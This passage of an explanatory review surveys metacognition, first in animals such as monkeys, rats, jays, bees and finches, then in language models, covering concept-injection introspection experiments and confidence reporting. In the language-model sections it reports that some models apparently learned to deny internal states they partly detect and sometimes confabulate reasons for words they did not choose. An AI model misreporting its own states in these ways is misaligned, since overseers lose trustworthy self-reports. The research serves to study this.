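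Capuchin monkeys did much worse in early experiments and rarely declined trials. An animal that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and a bold animal may accept those odds. In 2016, Beran and colleagues compared trials with two possible answers to trials with six, where a guess is right only one time in six. The capuchins declined more often when there were six. So at least some of their earlier failures probably reflected a tolerance for risk, and may be weak evidence of how well they could judge their own chances.

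Researchers have also watched apes for hesitation, a behavior that requires no training. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Suda and Call found that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans hesitated most on problems of medium difficulty and responded quickly to both the easiest and the hardest. Hesitation may reflect competition between two answers that both seem plausible. If it simply rose as the chance of success fell, the apes should have hesitated most on the hardest problems.

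### The objection from learning

A sceptic can explain many of these results without self-monitoring. Suppose an animal has learned how much reward each response usually brings for each tone. When a tone sounds clearly low, pressing "low" brings 9.5 drops on average. When it sounds close to the boundary, either answer brings about 5.5. Declining always brings 7. An animal that picks the response with the highest average reward will decline near the boundary, and it needs no knowledge of itself to do so.

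Such an animal can even pass the test in the table. Hearing is noisy, so the same tone sometimes sounds clearly low and sometimes close to the boundary. The animal answers in the first case and declines in the second, so it is more accurate when it chooses to answer than when it has to.

In a related argument, the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed in 2008 that an animal can be uncertain about the tone without representing its own uncertainty. It may have equally weak beliefs that the tone is high and that it is low. Neither is strong enough to make it act, so it hesitates and then takes the third option. Hampton warned in 2009 that several different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, including learned responses to outside cues, learned responses to the animal's own hesitation, and competition between responses.

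Smith's group tried to answer the objection by breaking the link between answers and rewards. Their monkeys got feedback only after several trials, and in scrambled order, so they could not tell which answers had been rewarded. One monkey still declined the hardest trials. However, Mike Le Pelley showed in 2012 that a simple reinforcement-learning model reproduces this pattern. Delayed feedback makes learning harder, but correct answers are still followed by more reward on average.

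Hampton's trials without a picture are harder to explain this way, because the monkeys had to decide before the test appeared. In 2015, Basile, Hampton and colleagues let monkeys choose between taking a memory test immediately and seeing the answer again first. The monkeys chose to see the answer when their memory was poor, both when it varied naturally and when the researchers had weakened it. The researchers tested seven explanations, including competition between responses and learned responses to the monkey's own behaviour, and found clear support only for the idea that the monkeys were monitoring the strength of their memories.

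Part of the dispute is about how much a mind must represent before it counts as monitoring itself. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* distinguishes procedural metacognition, in which internal cues guide behaviour through rules such as "if it is hard to remember, look again", from declarative metacognition, in which the animal must explicitly represent those rules. The best monkey results are good evidence for the procedural kind but can't show the declarative kind. A first-order system that registers how far its evidence lies from the decision criterion could produce most of these results.

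### Rats and the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2007, Foote and Crystal let rats decline a test of whether a sound was short or long. Short sounds lasted 2 to 3.6 seconds and long ones 4.4 to 8, according to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*. The rats declined more often when the duration was close to the middle of the range. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three. A blind guess also earned three on average, so a rat that cared only about the amount of food had no reason to decline, however unsure it was. Perhaps the rats declined because they disliked risk.

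The learning objection is especially strong here. *Metacognition in the rat*, a LessWrong forum post named after Foote and Crystal's paper, suggests that the rats learned a third category, "medium", for which declining was the right response. A rat that heard a medium sound and could not decline would have to press a lever at random, so its accuracy would drop on forced trials. Foote and Crystal later gave eight rats a lever that replayed the sound. If the rats had relied on this lever when unsure, they should have become less accurate without it, but they did not.

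Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, raise a further problem with tasks that let an animal decline to answer. An animal whose attention or motivation has lapsed may decline more often, and would also have answered badly if forced to answer. Each trial yields either an answer or a refusal, so this explanation is hard to rule out. Waiting tasks avoid the problem because the animal answers on every trial.

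In 2008, Kepecs and colleagues studied rats that smelled a mixture of two odours, chose a side according to which was stronger, and could then wait for a reward or abandon the trial and start another. While the rats waited, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired at rates that varied with the difficulty of the mixture, in opposite directions for right and wrong choices. The first-order model predicts this pattern for confidence.

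Lak and colleagues measured how long the rats would wait for a reward, which arrived 0.5 to 8 seconds after a correct choice. Wrong choices earned nothing and produced no signal, so the rats had to decide when to give up. The researchers also withheld the reward on 10–15% of correct choices to see how long the rats would wait.

Each second without a reward makes it more likely that the choice was wrong. The rat should leave once it can expect more from starting a new trial than from staying, and Lak and colleagues derive the best time to do so:

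waiting time = τ ln[(C/(1 − C)) × ((1 − κτ)/(κτ))]

C is the rat's confidence, τ describes the spread of the delays (1.5 seconds here), and κ is the rat's overall reward rate for the session. If κ is 0.1 rewards per second, a rat with a confidence of 0.5 should wait 2.6 seconds, one with 0.75 should wait 4.2 seconds, and one with 0.9 should wait 5.9 seconds. Even the rat that starts with a confidence of 0.9 should become less sure as it waits, because after 3 seconds the chance that its reward is still coming has fallen to about 55%.

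The ten rats behaved much as the formula predicts. Their choices were correct at about chance level when followed by short waits, and almost always correct when followed by the longest waits. As the mixtures got clearer, the rats waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after wrong ones.

The researchers then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats with a drug called muscimol. The rats chose as accurately as before, and their average wait did not change. But all four now waited less time after right choices and more time after wrong ones, so the length of a wait was a poorer guide to whether the choice was right. A loss of motivation would have shortened all the waits, and a damaged sense of time should have changed the average.

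Five other rats served as a check because the fine tubes that delivered the drug were in the wrong place. In three of them, the tubes lay outside the target region, and the drug affected neither the rats' choices nor how long they waited. In the other two, the drug probably also reached a brain area that processes smells, and the rats chose less accurately.

This is among the clearest evidence in any species that confidence-guided behaviour can be impaired while decisions are unaffected. It does not show that the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence. Lak and colleagues think it more likely that other areas compute choice and confidence together and pass the result on. In that case, silencing the region would act like adding noise to the readout of a first-order system. Masset, Ott and colleagues report in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*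 that single neurons there represent confidence regardless of which sense the rat used, and that their activity is related to more than one kind of behaviour. A region that receives confidence signals from many sources could well show the same pattern.

The rat result seems to conflict with the findings of Kwok and colleagues, whose monkeys with orbitofrontal damage showed no impairment. But they inferred confidence from response speed, and *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that in rats, waiting time reflects confidence much more faithfully than reaction time does. The monkeys also had a long time to recover, and the orbitofrontal cortex may not serve the same function in rats as in monkeys.

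In the pilot study *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, none of the four rats looked for missing information before making a choice.

### Birds and bees

Pigeons failed several early tests, some of which involved only three birds. Later studies with other tasks had more success. *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* (Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues, 2025) summarises this work, reporting that large-billed crows and some pigeons and bantams (small chickens) could judge an answer they had already given, but failed when they had to predict their performance before the test.

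Loconsole and colleagues tested prediction in seven jays. Each jay watched a researcher hide its favourite food under one of two red cups and then shuffle the cups, either once (easy trials) or three to four times (hard trials). The jay could lift one red cup or a blue cup that always held its second-favourite food. Three jays chose the blue cup on 71–75% of the hard trials and on 7–38% of the easy ones. When they picked a red cup on a hard trial, these three were right 80–83% of the time, while the other four were right 34–64% of the time.

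Loconsole and colleagues argue that a bird following a simple rule, such as "many moves, take the blue cup", would have been right only by chance when it picked a red one. But a bird that usually followed the rule and sometimes broke it would be right about the red cups as often as its eyesight and memory allowed, which might be 80%. Forced trials without the blue cup would have settled this, but the blue cup was there every time. The scores also rest on very few choices. One of the three birds, Dolci, picked a red cup on only about 12 hard trials and got 10 right.

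The passing criterion may also have been too strict. A bird passed only if it declined significantly more than half of the hard trials. A jay called Chinook failed even though it declined 43% of hard trials and 7% of easy ones, a difference in the expected direction.

In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Perry and Barron (2013) trained free-flying honeybees to land on whichever of two targets was above a black bar. The right target held sugar solution and the wrong one a bitter liquid. The task was harder when both targets were close to the bar. A bee could decline by flying on into a second chamber, except on forced trials, when it had to choose. In The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them*, Perry explains that the bees declined more often when the targets were close to the bar, and picked the right target more often when they could decline than on forced trials.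 They also transferred the declining behaviour to a new task.

Perry accepts that learning might explain why bees decline difficult trials, since a bee could come to associate declining with avoiding the bitter liquid. He adds that such learning may be no simpler for a brain than self-monitoring, because the bee would still have to tell difficult trials from easy ones. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, bees that made their first choice quickly were also more accurate. This finding fits either view, because the study compared 20 bees with one another, and the quick ones may just have learned the task better.

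### Do neuron counts predict performance?

If self-monitoring depended mainly on size, success in these tasks should rise with the number of neurons. The counts below are mostly from work by Suzana Herculano-Houzel, Seweryn Olkowicz and their colleagues. The second column covers the cerebral cortex or, in birds, the pallium, the corresponding part of the forebrain.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | Result |
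|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | About 1 million | None | Declines hard trials and is more accurate for it |
| Rat | 200 million | 31 million | Waits longer after right choices |
| Pigeon | 310 million | 72 million | Early failures, some later successes |
| Eurasian jay | 1.1 billion | 530 million | Three of seven declined most hard trials |
| Capuchin | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion | Declines more when guessing is risky |
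| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Succeeds at declining, betting and waiting |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Hardly tested |

Species' test results do not match their neuron counts. Honeybees passed a test with forced trials, while pigeons, with around 300 times as many neurons, failed several. Pigeons also have more neurons than rats, in the whole brain and in the forebrain, yet the evidence for self-monitoring is better in rats. Total neuron counts can also be misleading. About 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, compared with four-fifths of a human's, and its cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human cortex.

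The comparison is too confounded to show that numbers don't matter. The species did different tasks, using different senses, for different rewards and after different amounts of training. Capuchins seem to tolerate more risk than macaques, and the jays had eaten other food during the day. Nobody has made the species equally accurate on the underlying task and then compared their metacognitive efficiency. Related species are not independent evidence either, because they may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, notes that many groups of animals have never been studied and that nobody has formally analysed how the ability is spread across the evolutionary tree. Few failures have been published. One, *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, reports on an arctic fox that the researchers had thought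 a good candidate because arctic foxes bury food and have to remember where.

If honeybees or jays monitor their own certainty, even in the procedural sense, then self-monitoring does not require a layered cortex. The common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and that of bees and mammals more than 500 million years ago, so the ability may have evolved several times. It could still depend on a pattern of connections that different tissues can provide. In 2020, Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in parts of the pigeon and barn owl pallium run in a grid of horizontal and vertical paths, much as in mammalian cortex. Crows and their relatives have brains as large for their body size as those of monkeys and apes, according to *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size*. But anatomy alone is a poor guide to ability. Chittka, Skeels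 and colleagues (2025) point out in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* that chimpanzees have the brain areas that humans use for speech but do not speak.

### When self-monitoring pays

Unrelated species might evolve the same ability because they face the same problem. Watson simulated animals that repeatedly chose between a guaranteed payoff of 1 and a task that yielded R if they succeeded. Each animal inherited a bias towards or away from attempting the task, and a degree of metacognition, which made its estimate of its chances more accurate but reduced its payoff. Animals with higher payoffs left more offspring.

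An animal in this world should attempt the task whenever its chance of success is above 1/R. Suppose R is 4, so the threshold is 25%, and the chance is 5% on half of the occasions and 45% on the other half. An animal averages 1 per decision whether it always or never attempts the task, but one that can tell the occasions apart averages 1.4. Over a lifetime of 100 decisions it gains 40, well above the largest penalty for metacognition in Watson's simulations, which is 20. If the chances are instead 55% and 95%, both are above the threshold, so the animal should always attempt the task, and metacognition brings the penalty without any benefit.

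As this logic predicts, metacognition evolved in the simulations when the chance of success varied a lot, and most strongly when the task was usually hard but the reward for success was large. This is an evolutionary version of the claim that self-monitoring depends on training pressure. It could explain why a small-brained forager might have the ability while a larger-brained animal with a dependable food supply might not. But animals in Watson's model get better estimates just by accepting a penalty, so the model cannot show which circuits or how many neurons those estimates would take.

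### Error signals with a single job

Some animals have circuits that monitor just one thing. A young male zebra finch learns a song by copying an adult and then practises it thousands of times. No one rewards him for a good version, so his own brain has to evaluate his attempts.

In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches. About half the times a bird sang a particular syllable, a computer played a sound over it, so that the bird seemed to hear himself make a mistake. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, they fired more at the moment when the distortion might have occurred. The same sounds had no such effect when the bird was not singing. The pattern resembles a reward prediction error, with the quality of the song in place of food. Because about half the syllables were distorted, an undistorted one was better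 than the bird should have expected and a distorted one was worse.

The signal also affects learning. In 2018, two research groups raised or lowered the activity of these dopamine pathways depending on the pitch of a syllable, and the birds gradually changed their pitch. Kasdin and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine also follows song quality in young finches practising naturally, with no artificial distortion. Dopamine was higher after versions of the song that were better than expected for the bird's current stage of learning.

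African electric fish sense the weak electric fields of their prey, but they also produce electric pulses that can swamp those fields. Chittka and colleagues describe the general solution, in which an animal uses an efference copy, a copy of its own motor command, to cancel the sensations it causes itself. In 1981, Curtis Bell showed how these fish do it. He used a drug to stop the pulses while the fish's brains kept sending the command to produce them, and he paired each command with an artificial electric stimulus. When he switched the stimulus off after some minutes, many neurons now responded to the command alone with roughly the reverse of their earlier response to the stimulus. The brain had learned a negative image of the input that usually followed the command.

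The learning rule for the cerebellum illustrates how the fish cancels its own signal. Suppose a pulse adds 20 units to the activity of a sensory neuron and nearby prey adds 1. If the prediction starts at 0 and each pulse corrects half of the remaining error, the uncancelled part of the fish's own signal falls from 20 to 10, then 5, and is below 0.1 after eight pulses. The prey's single unit then stands out. The structure that does this in the fish also resembles the cerebellum anatomically, with parallel fibres that contact large cells much like Purkinje cells.

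Both circuits register facts about the animal's own performance or activity, in small brains. The finch's signal detects errors, since it differs between good and bad versions of a syllable. The fish's circuit predicts the effects of a command so that the fish can ignore them, whether the command is correct or faulty. Neither circuit's signal needs to be available for other decisions. For example, a finch whose dopamine neurons register a bad syllable may be unable to tell when it is about to guess wrong about where to find seeds.

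## How language models detect changes in their own internal states

The circuits in the finch and the electric fish each monitor one thing, and neither animal can describe what its circuit registers. Language models will describe their inner workings when asked, but they learned from human writing what such descriptions sound like, so a convincing answer may be confabulated. Researchers can test these answers by changing a model's internal state while keeping its input text the same, which nobody can do as cleanly with a human patient.

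### Routes for self-monitoring

A signal in a transformer can reach a monitoring process in two ways. While the model processes a token, later layers can read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The model also stores some results of its processing at every position in the text, and later positions can retrieve them through attention. Each attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" stored at each earlier position, and copies more of the "value" from positions where the two match well.

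Neither route leads back to earlier layers, and the output token carries very little of the state that produced it. Any part that monitors a process directly must therefore be in a later layer than that process.

### Four criteria for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for counting a model's description of its own state as introspective. Two of them are that the description must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning it would have been different if the state had been different. If a model calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to, its description is accurate but not grounded.

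Another criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the model's description of it inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If a model reads its own answers, notices that they keep mentioning bread, and concludes that it is thinking about bread, it does not meet this criterion. It has inferred its state from its output, much as the paralysed woman learned about her arm from a video.

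Lindsey's last criterion is a metacognitive representation, an internal record of the fact that the model reports about its state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because of the stimulation. That report is accurate and depends on the state, but the model registered nothing about the state before saying the word. Lindsey did not look for metacognitive representations directly. In the main experiment, Lindsey instead asked the model whether it had an unexpected thought at all. A tendency to say a particular word is not enough to answer that question.

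### Concept injection

The method, called concept injection, starts by finding a pattern of activity that stands for a concept. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records its residual stream at one layer just before it answers. Subtracting the average for many other words leaves a list of numbers that represents bread, the concept vector. Next, the researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. As the model processes this question and writes its answer, the researcher adds the vector to its state at the chosen layer:

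h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original state, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then name the right concept. The order matters because a model that wrote "bread" before reporting the thought could have inferred it from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

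Most trials still failed. The model often didn't report weak injections, and very strong ones dominated its answer. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Successful answers also contained details that nobody could check, such as a claim that the thought felt unusually intense.

Lindsey tested whether injected concept vectors simply made the model say "yes" more often. Injecting them while the model answered unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers. Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors, and even large ones led the model to claim detection in only 9 of 100 trials. Detection also depended heavily on the prompt. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

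### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey also ran an experiment closer to the way people recognise their own actions. A model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an arbitrary word such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. In the next turn, Lindsey asked the model whether it had meant to say the word, and it usually replied that it was an accident.

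Lindsey then repeated the experiment but injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 became less likely to disown the word and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it, much as people defended photographs they had never picked. Neither injecting an unrelated concept nor injecting "bread" after the prefilled word had this effect. The model must therefore have used its stored states from before the word appeared. If it had only reread the text and inferred what it would probably have said, changing those states should have made no difference.

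This resembles the brain's use of an efference copy. Before each word, the model's state contains a prediction of what it will say, and it can later compare this with the word that appeared. A prefilled word is like an arm that someone else has moved, because no matching command preceded it. The injection supplies the missing prediction, so the model can mistake the word for its own. Fotopoulou and colleagues' patients made a similar mistake about the rubber hand they had intended to move.

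The comparison has limits. Unlike an efference copy, the model's stored state exists before the word is chosen and also produces that word. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) also found that the mechanism behind explicit reports of prefills operates only when needed, just before the verdict, whereas the cerebellum appears to register mismatches all the time.

G. and Lindsey did find a more automatic signal, which appears in how certain a model is about the next token. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

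H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. Five models each read answers that all five had written to the same prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers, so the effect isn't just due to one model writing more predictable text.

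G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, given the model's prediction. Changing the signal changed the model's entropy. The model compares prediction with outcome without being prompted to. As in people, registering a mismatch and reporting it seem to depend on different mechanisms.

### A circuit behind the default "no"

Lindsey's experiments do not show how a model notices an injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit responsible in Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Besides attention, each layer has a part that processes every position separately. The researchers used a tool that breaks this part's activity into many small components, called features. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. As in Lindsey's experiments, the model reported no injected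 thoughts when nothing had been injected.

Some features in the later layers, called "gates", are active by default and push the model towards answering "No". An injected concept activates other features, called "evidence carriers", soon after the injection layer, and these suppress the gates. When the gates are suppressed enough, the model can report a thought.

The arrangement allows the model to respond to shifts in opposite directions. Suppose a gate normally has an activity of 10. One carrier responds only to shifts in one direction and another only to shifts in the opposite direction, and each lowers the gate's activity by 3 per unit of shift. A shift of 2 units in either direction lowers the activity to 4, and a shift of 4 units silences the gate. These numbers are invented, but the activity of the strongest real gate also peaks at zero injection and falls on both sides. Hundreds of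 thousands of carriers each contribute a little to this effect.

Macar and colleagues tested the gates by changing their activity. When they injected concepts but set the top 200 gates back to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate activity from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The evidence for the carriers is less direct. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the strongest gate's activity, but resetting the top-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly, probably because many others remained.

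A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". To test this, the researchers found the direction that best separated concepts the model often detected from concepts it rarely detected. They then split each vector into the part along that direction and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time with the matching part of a vector from the other group.

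| | Original vector | Part along the direction swapped | Everything else swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, often-detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Detection rate, rarely detected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

One direction may well contribute to detection, but it cannot be the whole mechanism, because swapping everything else would then have changed nothing. In another test, the researchers subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the difference, then injected its exact opposite. If detection depended on a single direction, the two injections should push the model in opposite directions along it, so at most one should be detected. Among pairs of often-detected concepts, both were detected 23.3% of the time.

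Naming the concept depends largely on different parts of the model from detecting it. To study naming alone, Macar and colleagues started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the word. Resetting the gates removed most of the detection but lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also worked best when the injection was in the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the late ones. The one-way flow of signals can explain this difference, because a late injection leaves few layers to detect it but affects the output almost directly.

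Most of this evidence comes from one model, and the features only approximate what the model computes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads rather than features, using three smaller models from different families. Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The models identified the correct token in 44% to 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The researchers had preselected concepts that worked well, so the rates for ordinary concepts would be lower.

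Zou and colleagues found one group of attention heads that affected whether models reported a position and another that affected which position they reported. In one test, they gave the first group signals from an injection at one token and gave the second group signals from an injection at a different token. The models named the second group's token on about 38–40% of trials and the first group's on 3–5%. Macar and colleagues had found no single head that mattered much. The two results are compatible because Zou and colleagues searched for heads that work together, and their task required the models to carry information from one position to another.

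### Noticing that something is odd

If detection and naming are separate, a model could detect an injected concept without being able to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found this in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer, but it named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer.

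The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

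The researchers also tried to affect naming and detection separately. Before the question, they made the model say the concept word instead of its usual "Ok". With an injection, this raised Qwen's correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the models never claimed to detect one, even though the strange word was in the text, so they were not just reacting to odd text.

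In other controls, an injection at some layers made the models as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a layer where this was rare, a strong injection led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands. Detection rates at layers like this one were higher than the rates of these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald believe that part of the effect is real. But a sizeable share of "yes" answers may have nothing to do with detecting the injection.

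Some models can name injected concepts better than these results suggest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than the models in Lindsey's study. Like Macar and colleagues, they started the model's answer with a claim of detection. Without an injection, the model's top completion was "elephant". When they injected a concept only while the model read the question, it named that concept on most trials.

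Gurnee and colleagues found that a model's report of an injected concept depended on a small part of the concept's representation, the part that makes the model more likely to say the word later. This part accounted for 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept vector, but injecting it alone worked almost as well as injecting the directions it was built from. The rest produced few reports, even at several times the strength. The answer began with a claim of detection, so the experiment shows that the model could retrieve a concept when asked, but not that it would have noticed the injection.

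### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may have registered an injected concept even if it answers "no" when asked about it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier exchange in the conversation and stopped before asking about them, so the model could detect the injection only through the states it had stored. With a plain question, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also explained how a transformer can access its earlier states and included a summary of Lindsey's findings, these figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

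The model must already have had the ability, which the plain question failed to bring out, because the added information gave it no new circuits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for the signal inside the model by converting the states of intermediate layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the final one. A strong "yes" appeared in the later layers and then faded in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late suppression in their models. In Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a moderate injection strength, with 7.3% false alarms. Some models therefore seem to have learned to deny internal states they can partly detect.

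Qwen did best, however, without accurate information, when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially prominent. Its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 84%, compared with about 70% for the accurate explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Because accuracy can depend this much on the prompt, testing a model with only one prompt can give a badly wrong estimate of what it can detect.

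### The entropy objection

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, offers a simpler explanation for many of these "yes" answers. *Introspection or entropy?* argues that an injection disturbs the model and makes it less certain of everything, including its usual "no". A model gives each possible token a score called a logit. If d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is:

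P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

Suppose an injection shrinks every such difference by 40%. With invented starting values, two questions might change like this:

| Question | d before | d after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | −6 | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −2 | −1.2 | 12% | 23% |

The score for the flat-Earth question changes more, but the model still almost always answers "no". Lindsey's control counted answers, so it could have missed a change in the score that left the answer the same.

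The post tested 14 open models from five families. On average, concept injections shifted scores on the detection question no more than scores on factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. The size of the shift depended largely on how certain the model was before the injection. The post also asked about one concept while injecting another, for example asking about oceans after injecting "masquerades". No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the two concepts matched. When models name the right concept in Lindsey-style experiments, the cause could therefore be the injection itself, which is still active while the model writes its answer and makes the concept word more likely.

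*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B, in which a general shift towards answering "yes" explained the entire effect. It adds that the problem may not arise in much larger models such as Claude Opus 4.

Pearson-Vogel's team replied in the comments that the post had left the injection on while the models answered, which adds noise and makes the concept word more likely. Their own method avoids both problems, and their model still often picked the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it was nearly always right about "programming" but never about "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this does not clearly show whether the model recognises the concept or is just more inclined to choose it. The stored states could still make a word more likely after the injection stops.

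The team's controls also give the entropy explanation some support. Injections raised "yes" answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, compared with up to 39.1 points on questions about injections. But random noise of the same size as a concept vector had almost no effect, which is hard to explain if any disturbance makes the model less certain.

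Shrinking the difference towards zero also cannot push "yes" above 50%, yet Gemma detected the concept "trees" 97% of the time. Results on Zou and colleagues' task are even harder to explain this way, because a model that had only become less certain might choose a position more often but would be no more likely to choose the right one than any other. The mismatch test counts more against knowledge of the concept than against detection, since a model that registers only that something is odd should answer "yes" whichever concept the question mentions. The entropy objection is therefore a good reason to distrust simple yes-or-no tests, especially in small models, but it does not explain the stronger results.

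### Whether noticing an anomaly is introspection

A model that can detect injections may still not be monitoring its internal states as such. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that something is unusual in every injection trial in Lindsey's design. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but injected nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often labelled these trials as injections. They could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers.

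Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own states as states, not just to react to them. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but few people would call it introspective. First-order models of human confidence raise the same problem.

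Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspective access if the report depends on an internal change, does not rely on the model reading its own output, and is not just a direct translation of the change into words. The dispute is largely about terminology, since the two sides mostly agree about what the models do. A circuit that registers unusual internal activity meets the broad definition of self-monitoring even if it cannot identify the source, but this ability is far from enough to tell a user why the model gave an answer.

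Researchers could narrow the disagreement by checking whether a strange prompt suppresses the same gates in Gemma as an injection does. If it does, the gates respond to oddness in general. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses another design that could help, in which a model that accepts images names the main object in a picture, says whether it detects an injected concept, and names that concept separately. An injected concept that the model mistakes for something in the picture therefore does not count as detected.

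## How well language models judge their own answers

Concept injection tests whether a model notices a disturbance introduced by a researcher. People who use chatbots have the more ordinary concern of whether the model can tell when its answer is wrong. Confidence measures developed for people can help answer that question, but a model's confidence can mean several different things.

### Three sources of confidence

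One source is the probabilities the model gives to its own words. Researchers usually average their logarithms over the answer:

average log-probability = (1/L) Σ log p_i

L is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average log probability is −0.51, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.6 per token.

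The simplest way to measure how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it for a number. Researchers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers name the same city, agreement is 70%.

A model's word probabilities, the consistency of its repeated answers and its stated confidence can indicate different levels of certainty. Suppose a model is sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". Its first word then has only a modest probability, even though every repeated answer names the same city. When the same model states its confidence, it may write "95" mainly because people often write that number when they feel sure.

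Only the number the model states is a self-report. Researchers calculate the other measures from outside, and these can differ between right and wrong answers even if the model never uses the difference, much as a brain can register an error that the person doesn't notice. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, describes several studies in which leading models largely failed to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, either in numbers or in phrases such as "it is likely that".

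### Stated scores fall on a few numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its scores, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

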